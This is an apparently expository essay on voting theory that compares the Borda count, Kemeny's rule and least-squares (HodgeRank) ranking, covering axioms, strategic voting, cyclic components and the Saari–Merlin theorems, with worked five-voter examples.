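The Borda count is the only rule that meets all six conditions. Kemeny's rule satisfies ranking consistency, which is much weaker than Young's reinforcement. MIIA is the condition that distinguishes the Borda count from the other rules in common use.

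One step of the proof, which involves only the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, applies directly to the five-voter profile. If each ballot has a third of the votes, A and B must tie. If one were ahead, say A, then renaming A as B, B as C and C as A would leave the profile unchanged, so B would also be ahead of C and C ahead of A, which is impossible in a ranking. For the comparison of A with B, MIIA makes ABC and CAB interchangeable, since A is directly above B on both. A and B therefore tie whenever those two ballots together have two thirds of the votes. By positive responsiveness, A is ahead if their share is larger and B is ahead if it is smaller. In the five-voter profile the share is three fifths, so B must rank above A. Anyone who wants A first has to reject one of the conditions, most obviously MIIA.

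The full theorem assumes a continuum of voters, so a ballot can have any share of the vote. Together with continuity, this guarantees that exact ties occur, and the proof works by locating them. Real electorates are finite, and Maskin left that case open. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the theorem to finitely many voters. They replaced continuity with a new axiom, which requires that a small change in the voters' preferences not change the outcome too much.

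With more than three alternatives, much weaker conditions are enough. In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2025) proves that for a finite electorate, MIIA, anonymity and neutrality leave only the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that always declares a complete tie. Requiring the rule to respect unanimous preferences excludes the last two. For infinitely many voters, the theorem also needs a technical condition called measurability, without which the axiom of choice yields some very strange rules. The exception is three alternatives, for which Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, found rules that satisfy MIIA but are far from the Borda count. Maskin cites one that meets all his conditions except ranking consistency.

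### What a critic can still deny

Once MIIA is accepted, these theorems leave few rules other than the Borda count, so the dispute is about MIIA and the argument from intensity. Maskin defends exchangeability for a society that chooses its voting rule before it knows what it will rank. Once the alternatives are known, the assumption can be plainly false. If C is a slightly worse version of B, voters who prefer B to A will rank C second however strong that preference is, so C's position shows only that C resembles B.

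A critic can also question the size of the effect. The Borda count treats a preference with one alternative in between as exactly twice as strong as a preference between neighbours. For three alternatives, exchangeability justifies this on average. The gap from top to bottom is the sum of the two smaller gaps. An observer who ignores whether the third alternative is above or below a neighbouring pair expects the pair's gap to be the average of the smaller gaps, which is half that sum. With four or more alternatives, the proportions are right only if successive places are equally far apart on average. A voter who likes one candidate and despises all the others, for example, doesn't fit that pattern.

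The count also compares the strength of different voters' preferences. A voter who ranks x two places above y exactly cancels two voters who rank y one place above x. Maskin points out that none of his axioms mentions such comparisons, which follow only from all the axioms together. Someone who thinks each person should have one equal vote on each pair, however strongly they feel, will reject these comparisons. Maskin allows that one might hold this view about political elections, but notes that the intensity of preferences is central to much of welfare economics.

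*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes a different weakening of Arrow's condition from MIIA, called Coherent IIA. Combined with five axioms that most familiar voting methods satisfy, it singles out Split Cycle, which accepts every majority preference except the weakest ones in cycles. The five-voter profile has no cycle, so A defeats B under Split Cycle. Both weakenings are reasonable in themselves, but they lead to opposite results on the same five ballots. The theorems identify the assumptions one must accept to prefer the Borda count, but don't establish whether those assumptions are right.

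### Insincere ballots and similar candidates

The three ABC voters in the example can make A win by voting dishonestly. If two of them move B to the bottom and submit ACB, the scores become A 6, B 5 and C 4. This tactic is called burying. If all three do it, the scores are A 6, B 4 and C 5, and C finishes above B although all five voters prefer B to C.

Burying can backfire badly when both sides try it. Suppose five voters rank A, B, C, five rank B, A, C and one ranks C, A, B. Honest ballots give A 16 points, B 15 and C 2. If the ten supporters of A and B all bury the rival candidate by ranking it last, C gets 12 points, A 11 and B 10, and C wins even though ten of the eleven voters consider it the worst candidate. Kemeny's rule would also elect C on these ballots, because C beats both A and B by 6 to 5. The French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method and gave it up, partly because its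 members had learned to manipulate it. Borda replied that he had intended the method only for honest people.

A party can also exploit the method when it nominates candidates, even if every voter is honest. Suppose A would beat B by 3:2, and B's party adds a candidate C whom everyone ranks just below B. The ballots are then three ABC and two BCA, which is the five-voter profile, and B wins. With k such copies, each supporter of B gives B a lead of k + 1 points over A, while each supporter of A still gives A a lead of only one. If B's supporters have a share p of the votes, B overtakes A when

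p(k + 1) > 1 − p

With 10% of the votes, nine copies are enough. Under Kemeny's rule, A stays first however many copies enter, because A still beats each of them. However, copies can change the Kemeny order when there is a cycle.

This seems to me the most serious practical objection to the Borda count, because the nominations violate the assumption that Maskin's argument needs. It matters much less when nobody with a stake in the result can add alternatives, as with the teams in a league or a fixed list of grant proposals.

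### How far a voter can gain

Every sensible method of ranking is vulnerable to insincere voting in some elections. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, calls a rule strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their true ranking, in Kendall tau distance, by submitting a different one. He proves that no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters alike and respect unanimous preferences on every pair. The theorem covers five or more alternatives with any even number of voters, and four alternatives when the number of voters is a multiple of four. Rules that meet all three conditions do exist for four alternatives with three or five voters.

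Lederer proved the two smallest cases by computer and extended them by induction. For two voters and five alternatives, there are 14,400 profiles, each with 120 possible results. He wrote the conditions as a logical formula with more than 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that the formula has no solution. He then checked the whole theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle.

With three alternatives, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof if ties are broken suitably, so no single voter in the five-voter profile can gain from lying. Under the Borda count, a single ABC voter can gain by submitting ACB. A and B then tie at 6 points, and an alphabetical tie-break produces ABC, that voter's true ranking.

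With four or more alternatives, Kemeny's rule can also be manipulated. Lederer gives an example with the ballots ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. The Kemeny order is DABC, which disagrees with the BCDA voter on four of the six pairs. If that voter submits CBDA instead, the result becomes CDAB, which disagrees with their true ranking on only three pairs.

To compare rules, Lederer counts the pairs on which the result agrees with a voter's true ranking, and divides the number after a successful lie by the number after an honest vote. The largest possible value of this fraction is the rule's incentive ratio. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. For four or more alternatives he finds:

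| Rule | Incentive ratio with n alternatives | With ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal Compromise | n − 2 | 8 |
| Kemeny's rule | from n(n−1)/2 − n to n(n−1)/2 | 35 to 45 |
| Squared Kemeny | n(n−1)/2 | 45 |
| Borda count and all other positional rules | unbounded | unbounded |

The Minimal Compromise rule sorts the alternatives by the worst place any voter gives them. Its ratio is low, but in a large electorate almost every alternative is somebody's last choice, so the rule returns mostly ties. When rankings are complete, least squares gives the same order as the Borda count and is just as open to manipulation.

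The unbounded ratio makes the Borda count look worse than it is. It arises because a voter who gets no pair right by voting honestly can gain at least one by voting dishonestly, and any gain divided by zero is infinite. Under Kemeny's rule, such a voter can gain nothing. Some gains under the Borda count are large, however. Suppose there are ten alternatives and every possible ranking appears on exactly one ballot, so that all the scores tie and the tie-break returns the reverse of one voter's ranking. That voter can go from 0 correct pairs to 20 out of 45 by moving their favourite down to sixth place. In Lederer's worst example for Kemeny's rule with ten alternatives, a voter goes from 1 correct pair to 35, which is a bigger gain in pairs despite the smaller ratio.

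These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a voter could gain by lying in a real election. To find a lie that helps, a voter also needs to know a good deal about the other ballots. But to bury the strongest rival under the Borda count, a voter often needs to know only who that rival is.

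## The case for least-squares scores

The Borda count compares vote totals, which is fair only if all the alternatives have faced the same opponents equally often. Teams halfway through a league season have not, and a team with eight wins over weak opponents may well be worse than one with six wins over strong ones. Least squares accounts for the strength of opponents by fitting all the scores together, so each alternative's score depends on those of the opponents it faced.

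### From psychology to HodgeRank

The method comes from psychology. In the 1920s Louis Thurstone began placing things such as social values on a numerical scale by asking people to compare them two at a time. Frederick Mosteller showed in 1951 that the usual way of calculating the scale values was a least-squares fit, and in 1956 Harold Gulliksen extended the calculation to data with missing pairs.

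In *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (2010), Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts credit the first version to Leake, who used it to rank football teams in 1976, two decades after Gulliksen. They also note that Massey's method for rating sports teams solves the same equations.

Jiang and colleagues reached the method through geometry. They named their version HodgeRank after Hodge theory, which separates a flow that runs downhill from flows that run in circles. They argued that a ranking alone is incomplete, and that an analyst should also examine the part of the margins that no set of scores can reproduce.

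### The equations

Least squares looks for the scores s that minimise

sum over compared pairs of w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j))²

where w(i,j) is the number of comparisons between i and j. Pairs that nobody has compared don't appear in the sum.

With these weights, every comparison counts once. If a vote for i over j counts as +1 and a vote for j over i as −1, then Y(i,j) is the average vote on the pair. The sum of the squared differences between s(i) − s(j) and the individual votes equals w(i,j) times the squared difference between s(i) − s(j) and Y(i,j), plus a constant that does not depend on the scores. Fitting the weighted margins therefore gives the same scores as fitting the individual votes.

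At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the sum unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each s(i) is zero. This gives one equation for each alternative, and together they make up the normal equations:

sum over j of w(i,j) × (s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j of w(i,j) × Y(i,j)

When the data are votes, the right-hand side is i's wins minus its losses, and the left-hand side is the difference that the scores predict. The scores therefore reproduce each alternative's overall record exactly, even where they don't match individual results. Solving the equation for s(i) shows how the scores correct for opponents. An alternative's score is the average, over all its comparisons, of the opponent's score plus the margin against that opponent.

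The coefficients of the scores form a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Row i has alternative i's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and −w(i,j) in each other column j. The matrix depends only on how often each pair was compared, so if the results change but these counts don't, only the right-hand side changes.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between alternatives unchanged, so the scores are usually required to sum to zero. The solution is then unique exactly when the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two alternatives. Uniqueness in a connected graph follows from subtracting one solution from another. The right-hand sides cancel, so the difference between an alternative's two scores must equal the weighted average of its neighbours' differences. The alternative with the largest difference can satisfy this only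 if all its neighbours have the same difference. The same then holds for their neighbours, and eventually for every alternative. The two solutions therefore differ by a constant, which must be zero because both sets of scores sum to zero. If the graph is not connected, each connected piece is a separate ranking problem, and the data provide no basis for placing one piece above another.

### The five-voter profile

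In the five-voter profile, every pair has five votes. Wins minus losses come to 6 − 4 = 2 for A, 7 − 3 = 4 for B and 2 − 8 = −6 for C, so the normal equations are:

10 s(A) − 5 s(B) − 5 s(C) = 2

10 s(B) − 5 s(A) − 5 s(C) = 4

10 s(C) − 5 s(A) − 5 s(B) = −6

Because the scores sum to zero, −5 s(B) − 5 s(C) equals 5 s(A), and the first equation becomes 15 s(A) = 2. The other two simplify in the same way. The scores are 0.133 for A, 0.267 for B and −0.400 for C, which gives the Borda order, BAC.

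| Pair | Observed margin | Difference of scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.200 | −0.133 | 0.333 |
| B over C | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| C over A | −0.200 | −0.533 | 0.333 |

The residual is a loop of strength 1/3 from A to B to C and back to A. It is large enough that the scores put B ahead of A, even though the majority prefers A.

### The gradient and cyclic components

Least squares always splits the margins in this way. The differences between the scores form the gradient component, and the residuals form the cyclic component. To see that the residuals always run in loops, write R(i,j) for the residual on a pair and subtract the left-hand side of the normal equation from the right:

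sum over j of w(i,j) × R(i,j) = 0

We can treat w(i,j) × R(i,j) as a flow from i to j. The equation means that as much flows out of each alternative as flows in. A walk that follows the flow can therefore always continue, so it must eventually complete a loop. Subtracting that loop leaves a smaller flow that still balances everywhere, and repeating the step breaks the whole residual into loops.

The two components are also orthogonal. The differences of any set of scores cancel around a loop, so the products of the weights, the residual and the fitted differences sum to zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared sizes of the components therefore add up to the squared size of the margins. For the five-voter profile, leaving out the equal weights, the squared sizes are 0.747 and 0.333, which add up to 0.2² + 0.2² + 1.0² = 1.08. Because the components are orthogonal, fitting scores to the residual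 would give every alternative zero, so the residual contains no further information about the scores.

Although the five-voter profile has no majority cycle, the loop accounts for nearly a third of the squared size of its margins.

### What the scores offer

Scores preserve the size of preferences, which a ranking discards. The clearest example from Jiang and colleagues concerns exchange rates among seven currencies. In November 2007 a US dollar bought 0.6869 euros and a euro bought 0.6974 pounds. The product is 0.479, which was also the direct rate from dollars to pounds. The logarithms of the rates were consistent throughout, so least squares recovered a value for each currency and left no residual. A ranking of the seven currencies would be no use for changing money, because it would not give the rates between them.

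Least squares also works when some pairs of alternatives have not been compared directly, because a chain of comparisons is enough to relate them. If A beats B by three goals, B beats C by two, and no other matches are played, A's score is five higher than C's. The reliability of these indirect estimates depends on how evenly the comparisons are spread.

Proponents most value the residual, which Jiang and colleagues call a "certificate of reliability". A small residual means that the scores account for most of the data, but when it is large, proponents see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the loops. They add that the loops need not be errors, because a group's real preferences can be cyclic. Kemeny's rule has a similar measure, the number of judgements its ranking contradicts, but this number does not split the data into explained and unexplained shares that sum to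 100%.

The equations are easy to extend. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) ranks items from the judgements of paid online workers, and adds a constant for each worker to absorb any tendency to favour an item because of its position in the pair. A similar term can represent home advantage in sport. Xu and colleagues also show that least squares is the maximum-likelihood method if the residuals are Gaussian noise, though Hirani and colleagues prefer to treat the fit as a projection that needs no statistical model.

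### Should loops count for nothing?

Csató (2017), in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method*, proved that on complete data least squares is the only method that meets two conditions. He works with ratios, such as "A is twice as good as B", and fits their logarithms. Restated for margins, the conditions are:

- Correctness: if the margins are exactly the differences of some set of scores, the method returns those scores.
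- Invariance to loops: adding the same amount to Y(i,j), Y(j,k) and Y(k,i) does not change the scores.

Csató motivates the condition on loops with an example in which player A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by equal margins. Turning all three results into draws, or reversing them all, should not affect the final ranking.

The proof adjusts one triangle at a time, each containing the first alternative, until the whole table is consistent. This takes at most (n−1)(n−2)/2 steps. Correctness then determines the scores for the adjusted table, and by the condition on loops the original table has the same scores. The five-voter profile needs one step, which subtracts 1/3 from the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A. The resulting margins of −0.133, 0.667 and −0.533 are consistent, so any method that meets both conditions must put B ahead of A.

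Hardly anyone would reject correctness, so the dispute is about loops. Csató concedes that one comparison in a triangle may contain all the error, but he thinks it reasonable to adjust all three equally when nothing in the data shows which one is wrong. A supporter of Condorcet winners can answer that no comparison in the five-voter profile is at fault, because its majorities are already in order, yet the adjustment turns A's 3:2 majority over B into a lead for B. Csató claims only that anyone who accepts his conditions must use least squares, without insisting that the conditions are right.

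### Four ways of forming a margin

The scores also depend on how the analyst forms the margins. Each of the four common methods is robust to some distortions of the data and makes its own assumption about what the numbers mean.

| Margin | What does not affect it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in ratings | A viewer who adds a constant to every rating | One star means the same anywhere on the scale and to every viewer |
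| Average logarithm of the ratio | A viewer who multiplies every rating by a constant | Ratios are meaningful, so 4 stars against 2 equals 2 against 1 |
| Difference in win shares | Any change to a viewer's ratings that keeps their order | The share of wins rises in a straight line with the difference in scores |
| Logarithm of the odds | Any change to a viewer's ratings that keeps their order | Odds multiply along a chain, as in the Bradley–Terry model |

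Win shares and log odds belong to a family of margins described by Xu and colleagues. If the probability of i beating j is a fixed increasing function of s(i) − s(j), applying the inverse of that function to the observed share of wins gives the margin to fit. A linear function gives win shares, a logistic function gives log odds, and the cumulative normal function gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Mosteller also proposed an angular transformation, which makes the random error in a margin roughly the same size for any share of wins.

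Win shares and log odds both work poorly for one-sided results. With win shares, even a unanimous vote for ABC is cardinally inconsistent, and least squares leaves a loop of strength 1/3. The log odds of a unanimous result are infinite, so the five-voter profile, in which B beats C by 5:0, has no log-odds fit until someone adjusts that result.

The choice between win shares and log odds can change the winner. Suppose 100 voters prefer B to A by 55:45, B to C by 90:10 and A to C by 99:1. With win shares, B scores 0.300 and A 0.293, so B comes first. With log odds, A scores 1.46 and B only 0.80. A's share of the vote against C is only nine percentage points higher than B's, but its odds are 11 times as high, and on the log-odds scale that difference outweighs B's majority over A.

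Jiang and colleagues found a milder effect when they ranked six films from Netflix ratings with three of these margins. *Interview with the Vampire*, *Dune* and *The Waterboy* always came fourth, fifth and sixth, but the top three changed places:

| Margin | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in ratings | *Shakespeare in Love* | *Witness* | *October Sky* |
| Logarithm of the ratio | *Witness* | *Shakespeare in Love* | *October Sky* |
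| Difference in win shares | *Shakespeare in Love* | *October Sky* | *Witness* |

The residuals were tiny in all three cases, so a good fit does not guarantee that the order will stay the same when the scale changes. Jiang and colleagues preferred win shares, which left the smallest residual and agreed with an independent set of review scores better than plain average ratings did. But the order from win shares contradicts the review scores on three pairs of films, compared with two for the order from differences in ratings. Six films are too few to settle which scale is best, but the example does not support choosing the one with the smallest residual.

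A defender can reply that any method that uses magnitudes has this problem. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, observes that if no order-preserving change to the margins can affect a method's ranking, the method must use only their signs. In practice, analysts can choose a scale that suits the data, such as log ratios for prices and differences for goals, and check whether the order changes on another reasonable scale.

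### Other ways of measuring the misfit

Squaring the errors is a further choice. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which gives less influence to a few wildly wrong comparisons. In the five-voter profile, this criterion does not determine who comes first. The margins miss consistency by 1 in total, and the sum of the absolute errors is the same however that 1 is divided among the pairs. Assigning all of it to A against C puts A ahead of B by 0.2, while assigning all of it to A against B puts B ahead by 0.8. Least squares divides it equally here, because three errors of 1/3 have a smaller sum of squares than any other division.

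*Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) proposes a compromise. Its method searches for a small number of outliers that could explain much of the cyclic component, treats them separately, and keeps squared errors for ordinary comparisons.

### Tran's theorem

Tran compares least squares with two other ways of scoring a complete table of ratios, where X(i,j) is how many times better i is than j. The principal eigenvector, which Thomas Saaty introduced for business decisions, makes the score of i proportional to the sum over all j of X(i,j) times the score of j. The tropical eigenvector uses the largest of those products instead of their sum. Its scores minimize the largest error on a logarithmic scale.

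Tran proved that with four or more alternatives, any two of the three methods can produce any two orders on the same table, including exact opposites.

The proof for least squares and the tropical eigenvector begins with a purely cyclic table. Least squares gives every alternative a score of zero, but Tran chooses the loops so that the tropical eigenvector ranks the alternatives without ties. Relabelling the alternatives can produce any order. Tran then adds a very small gradient component with a different order. Least squares returns the new order because its scores depend only on the gradient component. The tropical ranking stays the same because the addition is too small to change it.

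The theorem rules out any general guarantee that the methods will roughly agree, but it does not show how often they disagree. Tran leaves that question open, and the tables in the proof consist almost entirely of loops. With three alternatives, the three methods always give the same scores, and on consistent data of any size they all recover the true scores. *On the similarity between ranking vectors in the pairwise comparison method* (2020) gives a way to estimate how much the results of least squares and the principal eigenvector can differ.

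Tran also gives an example with four alternatives in which the ratios are all moderate, between 0.63 and 1.57. Least squares and the principal eigenvector both return the order 3, 4, 1, 2, while the tropical eigenvector returns 1, 3, 2, 4. Saaty's consistency index for the table is 0.07, below the recommended limit of 0.1, so a user relying on that index would see no problem. The least-squares residual shows the problem clearly, because the cyclic component makes up about 87% of the squared size of the log ratios.

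Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, raises every ratio to a power k, takes the principal eigenvector of the resulting matrix, and then takes the k-th root of its entries. As k approaches zero, the scores approach those of least squares, and as k grows without limit, they approach the tropical eigenvector. On a logarithmic scale, raising the ratios to the power k multiplies every margin by k, which only changes the unit of measurement. The order from the principal eigenvector can depend on that unit, but the order from least squares cannot, because doubling every margin doubles every score.

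## When the three rankings agree on complete data, and how far they can differ

On complete and balanced data, least squares and the Borda count always give the same order. Kemeny's rule can give a different order, but only if the margins have a cyclic component.

### Least squares and the Borda count

The proof starts from the normal equations. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, that number multiplies both sides and cancels:

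sum over j of (s(i) − s(j)) = sum over j of Y(i,j)

The scores sum to zero, so the left-hand side is n × s(i), and therefore

s(i) = (1/n) × sum over j of Y(i,j)

A least-squares score is thus the alternative's average margin, if one counts a margin of zero against itself. The Borda score is the average score plus half the alternative's margins in votes, so with v voters

Borda score of i = (n − 1)v/2 + (nv/2) × s(i)

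Each alternative's Borda score is its least-squares score multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Both numbers are the same for every alternative, so the two methods give the same order, including ties. In the five-voter profile, the Borda score is 5 + 7.5 × s(i), which converts least-squares scores of 0.133, 0.267 and −0.400 into 6, 7 and 2.

| Method | Result for A, B and C | Order |
|---|---|---|
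| Kemeny's rule | 4 disagreements, the fewest possible | ABC |
| Borda count | 6, 7 and 2 points | BAC |
| Least squares | 0.133, 0.267 and −0.400 | BAC |

Fujishige and Nakada's least-squares result is separate because it concerns the points on the ballots, not the pairwise margins. The proof above also requires every pair to have the same number of comparisons. When some pairs have more than others, least squares and the Borda count can give different rankings.

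### The same error over a different set

Kemeny's rule minimises the same squared error as least squares, but over the margins of +1 or −1 that an order assigns to pairs rather than over differences of scores. For the five-voter profile, the best scores leave a squared error of 0.333 and the best order, ABC, leaves 1.28. Jiang and colleagues prove that Kemeny's rule is equivalent to this minimisation for any data made up of individual votes of +1 or −1, even if voters have skipped some pairs. Replacing 1 with another positive number, such as 0.5, in the margins an order assigns would change the errors but not which order has the smallest.

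With three alternatives, the difference between the two searches can be drawn. Saari and Merlin (2000), in *A geometric examination of Kemeny's rule*, plot the margins Y(A,B), Y(B,C) and Y(C,A) as a point in a cube with sides from −1 to 1. Each ballot is a corner of the cube, so ABC is at (1, 1, −1). Six of the eight corners represent orders, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), represent cycles, which no voter can submit. A profile is represented by the average of its voters' corners. The three planes on which a pair ties divide the cube into eight smaller cubes, one at each corner, and the six at corners representing orders make up the transitive region.

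Consistent margins satisfy Y(A,B) + Y(B,C) + Y(C,A) = 0, which defines a tilted plane through the centre of the cube. Least squares projects the profile perpendicularly onto this plane, so it changes all three margins by the same amount. Kemeny's rule leaves the profile unchanged if it already lies in the transitive region. Otherwise it moves the profile to the nearest part of that region, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes in the margins.

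The five-voter profile is at (0.2, 1.0, −0.2), inside the small cube for ABC, so Kemeny's rule returns ABC. Its coordinates add up to 1, so least squares subtracts 1/3 from each, which gives (−0.133, 0.667, −0.533). The perpendicular from the first point to the second crosses the plane where A and B tie, so least squares ranks B above A.

Saari and Merlin give an example in which both Kemeny's rule and least squares have to change the margins. Of 19 voters, six rank A, B, C, three rank B, A, C, five rank B, C, A and five rank C, A, B. A beats B by 11 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 5 and C beats A by 10 to 9, so the profile is at (3/19, 9/19, 1/19), in the small cube of a cycle. Kemeny's rule makes the smallest change that breaks the cycle, removing C's lead of 1/19 over A, and returns ABC. Least squares subtracts 13/57 from all three margins and returns BAC, the same order as the Borda scores of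 20 for A, 22 for B and 15 for C.

The choice of absolute distance matters once there are four alternatives. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes, C and D each beat A by 3, and B beats both C and D by 9. Reversing A's majority over B breaks both cycles and gives a distance of 5. Reversing the two majorities against A also breaks them but gives a distance of 3 + 3 = 6, so Kemeny's rule chooses the first. Under straight-line distance the second would be closer, because the square root of 3² + 3² is only 4.2. Zwicker points out that straight-line distance does give Kemeny's rule if it is measured to the corners instead of to the edge of the region.

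### Deleting the cyclic component

Define an order's agreement total as the sum of Y(i,j) over all pairs in which the order places i above j. Kemeny's rule picks the order with the largest total, since with v voters

total disagreements = (v/2) × (number of pairs − agreement total)

Each margin is a difference of scores plus a residual, Y(i,j) = s(i) − s(j) + R(i,j), so the agreement total also splits in two:

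agreement total = sum of (s(i) − s(j)) + sum of R(i,j), over all pairs with i above j

The first sum is the gradient term and the second is the cyclic term. In the gradient term, the score of the top alternative has coefficient n − 1, the next has n − 3, and so on down to −(n − 1) for the last. Sorting the alternatives from highest to lowest score maximizes this sum, because whenever a lower score is ranked directly above a higher one, swapping them raises the sum by twice the difference between them. If the cyclic component were removed from the margins, Kemeny's rule would therefore return the Borda order.

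| Order | Gradient term | Cyclic term | Agreement total | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1.067 | 0.333 | 1.4 | 4 |
| BAC | 1.333 | −0.333 | 1.0 | 5 |
| BCA | 0.267 | 0.333 | 0.6 | 6 |
| ACB | −0.267 | −0.333 | −0.6 | 9 |
| CAB | −1.333 | 0.333 | −1.0 | 10 |
| CBA | −1.067 | −0.333 | −1.4 | 11 |

In the five-voter profile, BAC has the largest gradient term, 0.267 more than ABC's. The cyclic term favours ABC by a larger margin, 0.667.

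The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have the same cyclic term because they are rotations of one another. Moving the top alternative of ABC to the bottom gives BCA, and repeating the move gives CAB. With any number of alternatives, this move leaves the cyclic term unchanged. It reverses the sign of each of the moved alternative's residuals, which add up to zero because the flow out of each alternative equals the flow in. The cyclic term can therefore affect only the choice between families of rotations, and the scores determine the choice within a family.

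Saari thinks the cyclic component should be removed. In his account, Kemeny's rule removes only enough of it to produce an order, and the remainder causes the rule's oddities. His argument is about what the cycles mean, and the algebra neither supports nor refutes it.

### When the loops are too weak to matter

If the split leaves a residual on every pair that is smaller than the gap between the pair's scores, a majority prefers the higher-scoring alternative in each pair. The majorities then form no cycle, and Kemeny's rule returns the Borda order.

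An analyst can calculate the residuals directly from the triangles. On complete and balanced data,

R(i,j) = (1/n) × sum over k of (Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) + Y(k,i))

so the residual on a pair is the sum of the curls of all the triangles that contain it, divided by n. Jiang and colleagues use a related warning sign, the relative curl, which is one triangle's curl divided by three times the gap in scores. A relative curl above 1 in size means that the loop around that triangle is stronger than the difference between the two alternatives. Among their six Netflix films, only two relative curls passed that mark, at 3.6 and 4.1, and both belonged to triangles containing *October Sky* and *Witness*. With win shares, those films scored 0.111 and 0.107. They are also two of the films that change places when the margins are formed differently, so the warning was a good one.

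The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the direction of the loops. Saari and Merlin analyse four alternatives whose scores are in the order ABCD and add a loop in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. A strong enough loop turns A's majority over D into a defeat, but Kemeny's rule returns ABCD however strong the loop becomes, because that order has both the largest gradient term and the largest cyclic term. A loop in the other direction does change the result. If the four scores are evenly spaced, Kemeny's rule switches to BADC as soon as the loop outweighs the gaps between neighbouring scores.

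For three alternatives, Kemeny's rule and the Borda count return different orders exactly when the loop runs against the Borda order and is stronger than the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring scores. Each ballot has a curl of 1 or −1, so rankings of three alternatives cannot produce a loop stronger than 1/3. A gap of 1/3 between scores is half a Borda point per voter. Kemeny's rule must therefore agree with the Borda count if first place leads second, and second leads third, by more than half a point per voter. With five voters, that means leads of more than 2.5 points. In the example, A is 4 points ahead of C but B is only 1 point ahead of A, so this guarantee does not apply.

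### Rules between the two

Since the Borda count ignores the cyclic term and Kemeny's rule gives it full weight, there is a whole range of rules between them:

choose the order with the largest value of (gradient term) + λ × (cyclic term)

With λ = 0 this gives the Borda order, and with λ = 1 the Kemeny order. Crisman and Orrison (2015), in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory*, derive the same family by splitting a profile into parts that stay separate however one relabels the candidates. The Borda count uses only one of the parts that can affect a ranking, and Kemeny's rule uses that part and one more. The ratio of the second part's weight to the first's determines the result. This ratio is 0 for the Borda count and 1/(n + 1) for Kemeny's rule, so λ is the ratio multiplied by n + 1.

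In the five-voter profile, BAC has the value 1.333 − 0.333λ and ABC has 1.067 + 0.333λ. The two are equal at λ = 0.4, so rules in the family with a smaller λ put B first and those with a larger λ put A first.

All these rules are neutral and satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings. Reinforcement holds because, when margins are counted in votes, an order's value for a merged electorate is the sum of its values for the separate electorates. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, only λ = 1 also satisfies their Condorcet property. The intermediate rules therefore have no comparable justification as the right compromise, and their main use so far has been theoretical. Crisman used them to study where the no-show paradox appears, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting.

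### Winners and losers

Saari and Merlin's best-known theorem has three parts, of which only the first is true, with a small qualification. It is that the Borda count always ranks Kemeny's first alternative strictly above Kemeny's last. The second part, that Kemeny's rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser, fails with five alternatives. The third, that any pair of orders can occur apart from these two restrictions, fails with six. Jiang and colleagues restate all three parts. Saari restates the first two, as do Crisman and Orrison.

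The Borda count never ranks Kemeny's last alternative above Kemeny's first. Moving the top alternative of a Kemeny order to the bottom changes the number of disagreements by the sum of that alternative's margins in votes. This sum cannot be negative, because the Kemeny order already has the fewest disagreements, so the top alternative's Borda score is at least average. In the same way, moving the bottom alternative to the top shows that its Borda score is at most average.

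If the Kemeny order is unique, both moves add disagreements, so the top alternative is strictly above average and the bottom one strictly below, as the theorem states. If the order is not unique, the top and bottom alternatives can tie. For example, the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB have three Kemeny orders, and the Borda count gives every alternative 3 points. The first and last alternatives in a Kemeny order can tie only when both moves produce other Kemeny orders.

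A counterexample to the second part needs 21 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 11 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 7 | E, C, D, A, B |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B |

More than half the ballots are ABCDE, so that is the only Kemeny order. The Borda scores are 54 for A, 33 for B, 55 for C, and 34 each for D and E. C is the Borda winner and B is the Borda loser, yet Kemeny's rule ranks B above C.

Saari and Merlin correctly observe in their proof that the loops do not distinguish between rotations of the same order, so the choice between rotations depends on the scores. They then assume that the scores favor a rotation with the Borda winner above the Borda loser, because that pair has the largest gap. But a rotation moves several alternatives at once, so the other gaps count too. In the example, the only rotation of ABCDE that places C above B is CDEAB, which moves both A and B to the bottom. B's score is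 9 points below the average of 42, but A's is 12 points above it. Moving both down therefore fits the scores worse overall, and CDEAB has six more disagreements than ABCDE.

The proof of the first part extends to any number of alternatives at the top. Moving the first k alternatives of a Kemeny order to the bottom as a block cannot reduce the disagreements, so the average Borda score of those k alternatives is at least the overall average. By the same reasoning, the average for the last k is at most the overall average. The first k therefore score at least as much in total as the last k.

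This is enough to show that the second part still holds for three or four alternatives, provided there is a single Borda winner. Suppose a Kemeny order places the Borda loser L above the winner W. L cannot come first, because its score is below average, and W cannot come last. With three alternatives, no order meets both conditions. With four, the order must be X, L, W, Z, and X and L together must score at least as much as W and Z together. But W scores more than X, and Z scores at least as much as L, so this is impossible too.

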